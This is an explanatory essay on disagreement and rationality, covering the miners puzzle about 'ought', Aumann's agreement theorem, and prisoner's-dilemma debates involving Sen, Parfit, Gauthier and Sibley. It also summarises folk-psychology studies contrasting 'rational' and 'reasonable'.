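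If all the facts count, known or unknown, the adviser is right and the rescuer is wrong. But then the rescuer can't decide what to do by asking what she ought to do, because she can't find out which shaft she ought to block. Kolodny and MacFarlane compare her to a driver approaching a blind crossing. Very probably no car is coming, and if none is, speeding across would be best, but the driver still shouldn't conclude that she ought to speed across.

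If what an agent ought to do depends only on her own information, the rescuer is right and the adviser's reply is false. But the adviser isn't trying to tell her what follows from her information, since she has already worked that out. Someone might answer that he gives her new information by speaking, and so makes his own advice true. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that he would then be talking about what she ought to do after hearing him, while she was talking about what she ought to do before, so he would have no reason to say "No". The answer also fails if she has good reason to distrust him. She then won't learn from him where the miners are, and his advice will stay false even though following it would save all ten.

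If "ought" depends on the speaker's information, both people are right, but they are talking past each other, like a person in Miami who says "It is warm here" and a person in Anchorage who says "No, it isn't". This is the relative reading applied to information instead of goals. A more flexible version uses whatever information is relevant to the conversation, such as everything the two know between them. Kolodny and MacFarlane reply that advice can come from unexpected people, such as physicists running an experiment in a neighbouring shaft who hear sounds from shaft A. If "ought" covers whatever such people might know, the rescuer no longer has good grounds for saying that she ought to block neither shaft.

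Kolodny and MacFarlane prefer a fourth account, on which the truth of the statement depends on the information of whoever is assessing it. "I ought to block neither shaft" is true when the rescuer assesses it and false when the adviser does. Nobody can accept both her statement and his from a single point of view, so the two contradict each other. Once she learns where the miners are, she should take back what she said, although it was sensible when she said it.

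Until she learns this, the four accounts give the following results:

| Whose information counts | "I ought to block neither" | "You ought to block A" | Do they contradict each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's in particular (all the facts) | False | True | Yes |
| The agent's | True | False | Yes |
| The speaker's | True | True | No |
| The assessor's | True for her, false for him | False for her, true for him | Yes |

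Giving "ought" two senses, one for the agent's information and one for all the facts, wouldn't be enough. Kolodny and MacFarlane imagine another adviser, who doesn't know where the miners are but knows how the water will behave. If the agent leaves both shafts open, a clay wall will collapse and seal off A, and all the water will go into B. If she blocks A, the sandbags will eventually give way and half the water will go into each shaft. He tells her to block A, which guarantees that nine miners survive. This advice doesn't follow from what she knows. It doesn't follow from all the facts either, because either blocking B or blocking neither shaft would save all ten, depending on where the miners are.

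Kolodny and MacFarlane introduced the case as a puzzle about logic. It is natural to say that if the miners are in A, the rescuer ought to block A, and that if they are in B, she ought to block B. Since they are in one or the other, it seems to follow that she ought to block one of the shafts, which is wrong. Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", is not always valid for the ordinary word "if". Willer, in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, argues that we can solve the puzzle without giving up the rule, and Caso (2025), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, offers another account of "ought". The adviser can tell the rescuer where the miners are before this debate is settled, and if she believes him, she will block A.

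This works because she wants to save as many miners as she can. Suppose a second rescuer cares only about saving all ten, and thinks losing one miner is as bad as losing them all. If he assigns a value of 1 to a complete rescue and 0 to anything else, blocking either shaft is worth 0.5 to him and blocking neither is worth 0. He can agree with her about everything they know and still want to block one of the shafts. Kolodny and MacFarlane accept that people with some extreme moral views might reject their verdict that she should block neither.

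Someone could extend the fourth account from information to goals. "We ought to block neither" would then be true when assessed by the first rescuer's goals and false when assessed by the second's. The two rescuers would contradict each other, but neither could persuade the other just by supplying a missing fact.

### Aumann's theorem

The adviser plainly knew more than the rescuer. Often each person knows something the other doesn't, and then it is less obvious who should change their verdict. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that under certain conditions two such people can't keep giving different probabilities for the same event.

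The theorem concerns two people with the same prior, meaning they would give every event the same probability if neither had private information. Each then learns something and arrives at a posterior, the probability she gives an event after learning it. If their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, the posteriors must be equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

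Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, which we can number 1 to 4. Suppose they are states of a mine, and a shaft will flood in states 1 and 4. Two engineers, Clara and David, have different instruments. Clara's shows whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and David's shows whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4. The true state is 1.

Clara knows the state is 1 or 2, so she gives a flood a probability of 1/2. David knows it is 1, 2 or 3, so he gives a flood a probability of 1/3. Each can work out the other's number, because Clara would say 1/2 in any of the four states and David would say 1/3 in both states Clara considers possible. But the numbers are not common knowledge, because David thinks the state may be 3. If it were, Clara would think it might be 4, and she wouldn't know whether David's number was 1/3 or 1.

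Now suppose that they take turns to announce their numbers:

1. Clara announces 1/2. David learns nothing, because she would have said this in any state.
2. David announces 1/3. This rules out state 4, in which he would have said 1. Clara already knew that the state wasn't 4.
3. Clara announces 1/2 again. If the state had been 3, David's announcement would have ruled out her only other possibility, and she would now have said 0. David can therefore rule out state 3.
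4. David now knows that the state is 1 or 2, and announces 1/2.

Clara never changed her number, but David learned something when she repeated it.

The proof of the theorem is short. Let S be the smallest set of states that contains the true one and that both people commonly know contains it. S divides into groups of states that Clara can't tell apart. If it is common knowledge that her posterior is q₁, it must be q₁ in every group, so it is also q₁ for S as a whole:

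probability(event and S) = q₁ × probability(S).

The same reasoning applied to David shows that the left-hand side also equals q₂ × probability(S), so q₁ = q₂. Before the announcements, S contained all four states. David's number was 1/3 in three of them and 1 in the fourth, so it wasn't common knowledge and the proof didn't apply. Afterwards, S contained only states 1 and 2.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis state the general rule for these conversations in *Rational Dialogues* (2023). After each announcement, the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have announced a different number. They had proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that two people with the same prior always reach agreement this way if their instruments can distinguish only finitely many possibilities.

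They may still not reach the probability they would have reached by sharing their information directly. Suppose that David's instrument instead shows whether the state belongs to {1, 3} or {2, 4}. Both engineers now say 1/2 in every state, so they agree at once and learn nothing. If they showed each other their instruments, they would know that the state is 1 and that the shaft will flood. Aumann's coin example also shows that different evidence can lead to the same probability. Someone who starts by considering every degree of bias equally likely will give heads a probability of 2/3 after tossing a single head, and also after tossing three heads and a tail.

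A bystander who hears only the probabilities two people announce can't easily tell whether their conversation is rational. They might both say 1/4 several times and then suddenly both say 3/4. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that any finite series of announcements could be part of a rational conversation, provided that when one person claims to be certain, the other immediately agrees.

Real people often disagree, and one explanation is that they have different priors. John Harsanyi held that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann recognised that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree about probabilities. He didn't think this evidence was conclusive, since such people may suspect each other of systematic biases.

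Even people with the same prior can disagree. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, notes that Aumann's proof makes four further assumptions. The two people must commonly know which prior they share, that each revises it in the standard way, that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it, and that neither has learned anything false. Lederman shows that if we weaken any one of these, the two may know each other's posteriors as fully as the theorem requires and still differ. A jury may therefore remain divided after a long and honest discussion even if every juror is rational.

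The theorem concerns the probability of an event. Utilities are not part of its assumptions or its conclusion, so it does not apply to differences in goals. Clara's number was evidence for David because both were estimating the same thing. A friend who would value life without his own voice at 0.9 is not estimating how much the singer values hers, so he and the singer can agree on every probability and still prefer different treatments.

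### Sorting out a dispute

Suppose that Nadia plans to leave a salaried job to open a bakery, and her brother calls this illogical. She thinks the bakery has a 0.5 chance of success, and he thinks it has a 0.2 chance. If she assigns 0 to a failed bakery, 1 to a successful one and 0.3 to keeping her job, she should open the bakery if its chance of success is above 0.3. They can sort out their dispute in three steps:

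1. Pool the information. They should exchange their evidence as well as their estimates. He tells her that a nearby supermarket is about to start baking bread, and she tells him that two cafés have promised to buy hers. They settle on a chance of 0.4.
2. Restate the verdict from the agent's goals. The bakery is now worth 0.4 to Nadia and the job 0.3. If her brother agrees that opening the bakery is logical given what she wants, they have settled that question. If he thinks she would miss her salary more than she expects, he is making a claim about her, and they can look for evidence.
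3. See whether what remains concerns goals or standards. Her brother may still say that he would keep the job. He may care more about security and value the job at 0.6. Or he may value it at 0.3, as she does, but square the chance of success, as a cautious person might under Buchak's rule, so that the bakery is worth only 0.16. If he is just as wary of risks that have nothing to do with losing a salary, the rule is the more likely explanation.

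They may not need to settle what remains. If Nadia is using her own savings, her brother can say he wouldn't do it himself and leave it at that. If she wants to borrow from him, they disagree in attitude and will have to bargain or try to persuade each other.

An instrumentalist considers a remaining disagreement about goals reasonable if both sets of goals are coherent. Nadia's brother can try to interest her in security, but he can't call her irrational for caring less about it than he does. The instrumentalist should also accept a disagreement about the two rules, unless she has an argument against one of them that relies on more than consistency.

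People who require an informed observer to agree will look more closely at the evidence. Suppose Nadia and her brother can't settle on 0.4, and agree only that the chance of success is between 0.2 and 0.5. On Gilboa and his colleagues' account, neither can prove the other wrong, so they can reasonably disagree even if they both value the job at 0.3. If the evidence showed that the chance was between 0.05 and 0.2, he could prove from her own goals that she should keep the job, and it would be unreasonable for her to continue to disagree.

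A value-based theorist will also ask whether Nadia's and her brother's goals are worth pursuing. Running a bakery and having a secure income are both worthwhile, so they may each be right about how to live. But if Nadia wanted to open the bakery only to ruin a former friend who runs one across the street, the theorist would say she had no good reason to do it, even if it was certain to succeed. An instrumentalist might dislike the plan just as much, but if it conflicted with nothing else Nadia wanted, he would have to treat his objection as a disagreement in attitude.

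## What players and a bystander call rational in a prisoner's dilemma

The singer and the accountant can choose their treatments separately, but in some situations each person's outcome depends on what both do. Two people may then choose the best means to their own goals and still get a result neither wanted. Game theorists, who study such choices, illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual story, the police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a lighter sentence for giving evidence against the other.

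Suppose Ruth and Sam play a version of it for points. Each must cooperate or defect without knowing what the other has chosen. They will play only once, and each wants only to get as many points as possible. Ruth's points come first in each pair:

| | Sam cooperates | Sam defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ruth defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Sam cooperates, Ruth gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better for her whatever he does, and the same reasoning applies to him. They both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

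A bystander wants Ruth and Sam to have the highest combined score, which is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. He would advise Ruth to cooperate whatever Sam does, because her cooperation raises the total from 5 to 6 if Sam cooperates and from 2 to 5 if Sam defects. If Ruth calls defecting rational and the bystander calls cooperating rational, they don't contradict each other, because each is judging by their own goal.

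The bystander's advice depends on the point values as well as his goal. If a lone defector got 7 points instead of 5, Ruth and Sam would each still do best by defecting, but a bystander who wanted the highest total would want exactly one of them to defect. A bystander who cared most about the player with fewer points would still want both to cooperate.

### The argument from symmetry

Dekel and Gul write in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* that most game theorists find nothing paradoxical in this conflict between individual and group incentives. Other people often object that Ruth and Sam face identical problems, so if both reason well they will choose alike. They conclude that the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each, and that Ruth should cooperate to get the 3.

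Dekel and Gul reply that this argument uses a conclusion of the analysis as an assumption. If both players are rational, both will defect, so they will choose alike. But when Ruth considers cooperating, she is considering a departure from what the analysis predicts, and she has no grounds for assuming that Sam will depart from it too.

Dekel and Gul deal with Newcomb's paradox in the same way. A genie who can predict people's choices has put a million dollars in a closed box if he predicted that a person would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted that she would also take a second box containing $1,000. Dekel and Gul would take both boxes, because the genie has already acted and taking the second box adds $1,000 whatever is in the closed one.

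Some decision theorists disagree because they think a person should treat her own choice as evidence about everything else, including what others will do. If Ruth thinks there is a probability p that Sam will choose as she does, cooperating is worth 3p on this view and defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p. She should then cooperate if p is above 5/7. Dekel and Gul's reply is still a reasonable objection, since her choice can be evidence of Sam's without affecting it. The two sides disagree about the right rule for choosing, although they assume the same goal for Ruth.

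### Caring about the other player

Suppose instead that Ruth's goal changes and she values each of Sam's points at w times one of her own. If he cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w to her and defecting is worth 5, so she should cooperate if w is above 2/3. If he defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so she should cooperate if w is above 1/4.

| Ruth's w | If Sam cooperates | If Sam defects |
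|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Defect | Defect |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Above 2/3 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

In the middle row, where w = 1/2, Ruth prefers to cooperate if Sam defects, because she would rather let him have 5 points than see both of them get 1. If he cooperates, she still prefers to defect and take the 5 herself. At w = 1, she has the same goal as the bystander.

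No value of w produces a player who cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, because w would have to be above 2/3 and below 1/4. Many people seem to behave this way, so their concern for others must depend on how those others behave.

If both players have a w below 1/4, they are still in a prisoner's dilemma. With a higher w they are playing a different game, even though the points in the first table haven't changed. Game theorists such as Ken Binmore therefore insist that the payoffs must include everything a player cares about. If Ruth cooperates in what looks like a prisoner's dilemma, they will first suspect that someone wrote down the wrong payoffs for her. Their claim that rational players defect is then hard to deny, but it is no longer a prediction about what people will do for points or money.

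### Sen on commitment

In *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen (1977) criticised revealed preference theory for counting anyone who chooses consistently as maximising her own utility, whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. Economists infer her preferences from her behaviour, then use those preferences to explain the same behaviour. Sen conceded that inconsistent choices could in principle refute the theory, but inconsistency is hard to establish in practice because people enjoy variety and their tastes change.

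His alternative relies on a distinction between self-interest, sympathy and commitment, which *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) treats as central to the argument. A man who tries to stop the torture of strangers acts from sympathy if hearing about it makes him ill, and from commitment if it leaves him no worse off but he thinks it is wrong.

The weight w describes sympathy fairly well. Suppose instead that Ruth would be happier with the 5 points and would not feel bad for Sam, but cooperates because she thinks it would be wrong to exploit him. Economists commonly use a single ranking to represent what a person chooses, what is good for her and what she thinks ought to happen. Ruth chooses to cooperate and thinks she ought to, even though she would be better off defecting. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes Sen as writing that a man with no use for such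 distinctions might be consistent but "must be a bit of a fool".

Harsanyi had already allowed each person two rankings, one for her own preferences and one for her ethical judgments. Sen objected that this gives her no basis for choosing when the two conflict, and proposed ranking the rankings themselves. Ruth might consider it morally best to rank outcomes by total points, less good to want to cooperate only if Sam does, and worst to care only about her own points. This describes her conflict better, but she still has to decide whether to act on the ranking she morally prefers.

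Her own preferences may give her a motive for wanting both players to act on such a ranking. In *Conclusion*, Peacock reports Sen's view that players who cooperate by following a moral rule do better as judged by their "true" preferences. If Ruth and Sam both cooperated, they would get 3 each instead of 1.

A game theorist can reply that Ruth evidently prefers not to exploit people, and include this in her payoffs, just as Maurice distinguished a restful stay at home from a cowardly one. The new payoffs will predict her choice correctly, but anyone who sees only them will conclude that she took what she wanted most, and won't learn that she gave up something she would have enjoyed. A preference ranking can include commitment if "prefers" means "would choose", but not if it means "would be better off with".

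Peacock adds that Sen also refuses to assume that a person's choices must serve some goal. If Sen is right, Ruth's cooperation may not be a means to anything, and we can't assess it by asking how well it serves her goals. An instrumentalist will probably answer that treating Sam fairly is her goal.

### Parfit on collective self-defeat

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asked whether prisoner's dilemmas refute the self-interest theory, according to which each person's supremely rational goal is for her own life to go as well as possible. He called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, each person thereby does worse by the goals it gives her than if nobody had followed it. If the points represent how well Ruth's and Sam's lives go, each gets 1 when both follow the self-interest theory and 3 when neither does.

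Ruth and Sam defect because their different goals conflict. If both wanted the largest total, both would cooperate and achieve it. Sharing a goal does not always guarantee success, though, since two people who want to meet may wait in different cafés.

Parfit did not think this refuted the self-interest theory, and his reason is convincing. The theory is about what each person has reason to do, and neither player could have done better by being the only one to break it. Ruth got 1 point because Sam defected, which she couldn't prevent. If she had cooperated, she would have got nothing.

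Parfit thought the same test was more damaging to ordinary morality, which also gives people different goals. Most people believe that parents should put their own children first. Suppose the points are benefits to Ruth's child and Sam's child. If each parent does what is best for their own child, each child gets 1 instead of 3. He argued that people are supposed to follow a morality together, so it is no defence to say that each parent did the best they could given what the other did. He concluded that such a morality needs revising.

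Instrumentalism is closer to the self-interest theory in this respect, because instrumentalists don't promise that everyone will do well. They can still advise Ruth and Sam to change their situation. If both agree beforehand to a fine of 2.5 points for defecting, and someone can enforce it, a defector gets 2.5 against a cooperator and −1.5 against another defector. Cooperating is then better in both cases, and when both cooperate, each gets 3. Both players have good reason to agree to the fine even if they care only about their own points.

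### Gauthier on the disposition to cooperate

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that rational people could manage without the fine. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever best serves her own goals. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate too, even when she could gain by exploiting them, and defects against everyone else.

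If people can see one another's dispositions, two constrained maximisers cooperate and get 3 each, while a straightforward maximiser finds nobody to exploit and gets 1. Gauthier concluded that it is rational both to become a constrained maximiser and to act as one when choosing. Constrained maximisers need not care about each other, so Ruth can be one even if her w is 0.

Gauthier allowed for the fact that people can't see one another's dispositions perfectly. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers and half are straightforward maximisers. Constrained maximisers recognise and cooperate with each other in 80% of their meetings, and both defect in the rest. A straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one in 20% of their meetings, and both defect in the rest. Constrained maximisers then average 0.5 × 2.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.7 points, and straightforward maximisers 0.5 × 1.8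 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.4. If exploitation succeeds 40% of the time, the averages become 1.6 and 1.8, and the straightforward maximisers do better. Whether Gauthier's disposition scores higher is therefore partly an empirical question about how well people can deceive each other.

Many philosophers accept that the disposition may benefit the person who has it but deny that acting on it is rational. When Ruth finally chooses, Sam has made or will make his choice without knowing hers, and she would get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. In Parfit's example, a robber threatens a man's family to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug even though it makes him act irrationally.

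Gauthier can reply that if Ruth were ready to reconsider at the last moment, Sam might have noticed and defected, so she can't keep the benefits of the disposition while being free to abandon it. That explains why she would want to be unable to reconsider, but it doesn't show that reconsidering and defecting would be a mistake, unless we judge an act by the disposition behind it instead of by its own results. Gauthier needs a separate argument for judging acts that way.

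### The rational and the reasonable

A bystander who accepts that Ruth's defection served her goals may still think something is wrong with it. The philosopher W. M. Sibley suggested the word "unreasonable" for this in a 1953 article, which Xavier translated into Portuguese as *O racional versus o razoável* (2025). He imagined two people, A and B, with equally strong claims to a commission. A can keep all the money and does so without regard to B. Sibley would call A selfish, wrong and unreasonable, but not irrational unless A has misjudged his own interests.

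For Sibley, a rational person understands her goals, chooses the ones she prefers after informed reflection, pursues them by effective means, and doesn't let emotion divert her. She considers how her acts affect others, but perhaps only because they might retaliate. A reasonable person gives other people's interests weight for their own sake and justifies her conduct by a principle that everyone concerned can appeal to. Sibley thought reason alone could not make an egoist care about others in this way. It could only give him grounds to behave reasonably when he would otherwise suffer for it.

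Sibley also considered a version in which A is rich and B faces ruin. People would say it is better for B to have the money, which Sibley took to mean better from the point of view of an informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator. The spectator can call A unreasonable on the facts given, but has to find out what A wants before calling him irrational. If A wanted to be fair, failed and later regretted it, he was irrational as well as unreasonable.

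Xavier notes that Rawls later took up Sibley's distinction. The distinction lets the bystander criticise Ruth without claiming that she has miscalculated but, as Sibley admitted, it gives her no reason to care if she doesn't want to be reasonable.

### What ordinary people expect

Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020), in *Folk standards of sound judgment*, investigated whether people keep the two ideas apart in everyday thinking. They asked 387 people recruited online what a rational person and a reasonable person would do in a prisoner's dilemma, which they disguised as a raffle:

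| | Would cooperate | Would defect |
|---|---|---|
| A rational person | 190 | 197 |
| A reasonable person | 303 | 84 |

While 78% expected a reasonable person to cooperate, only 49% expected a rational person to. Still, barely half the participants agreed with game theorists that a rational player defects. The others may have imagined a rational person who cares about the other player, or they may have reasoned from symmetry, but we can't tell which from the counts.

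Everyone in that experiment answered about both a reasonable and a rational person, which may have encouraged them to look for a contrast. The researchers avoided this in one of their studies of the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much of $10 to give to a stranger. They asked each of 986 people about only one kind of person, and participants still expected reasonable people to give more than rational people. The effect on what people say they would do themselves is small. In another experiment, 1,116 people described either a reasonable or a rational action they remembered and then said how much they would give. Those who described a reasonable action said $4.28 on average, compared with $3.96 for those who described a rational one.

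Participants distinguished being reasonable from being kind. In a two-round prisoner's dilemma, if a player had cooperated and the other had defected, they judged her both more rational and more reasonable if she defected in the second round, though they didn't think defecting was kind. If she had defected against a cooperator, they thought defecting again was about as rational as cooperating, but only cooperating was reasonable. Their reasonable person resembles the player whose choices no single w can describe. Someone who always gave Sam's points the same weight as her own would go on cooperating even if he kept defecting.

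People also distinguish between "rational" and "reasonable" when they write. Grossmann and colleagues examined the 100 nouns that most often followed each adjective in over 5 billion words of online news. Coders classified 33% of the nouns after "rational" as abstract or focused on the individual, compared with 6% after "reasonable". Journalists were also relatively more likely to write of "the" rational decision and "a" reasonable one, as if only one choice could be rational but several could be reasonable.

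In Pakistan, about 600 bank employees, street merchants and rural people who mostly barter also expected reasonable people to share more than rational people would. The difference was weakest among the bank employees, where it could have been due to chance, and more educated participants were less likely to expect it. A later study, *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good* by Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues (2025), included 2,130 people in Western samples and 697 Mandarin speakers in China. Participants regarded both rational and reasonable judgment as deliberate, so they weren't just contrasting calculation with feeling. They preferred rational people for roles with well-defined tasks and reasonable people for roles that require interpretation.

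In 2020, Grossmann and colleagues also asked participants whom they would want to represent each side in economic games, negotiations and legal disputes. Participants generally favoured a rational agent for themselves and a reasonable one for the other party. If both sides get the agent they want for themselves, two rational agents will face each other. In Ruth and Sam's game, each side will then get 1 point if the agents reason as game theorists expect.
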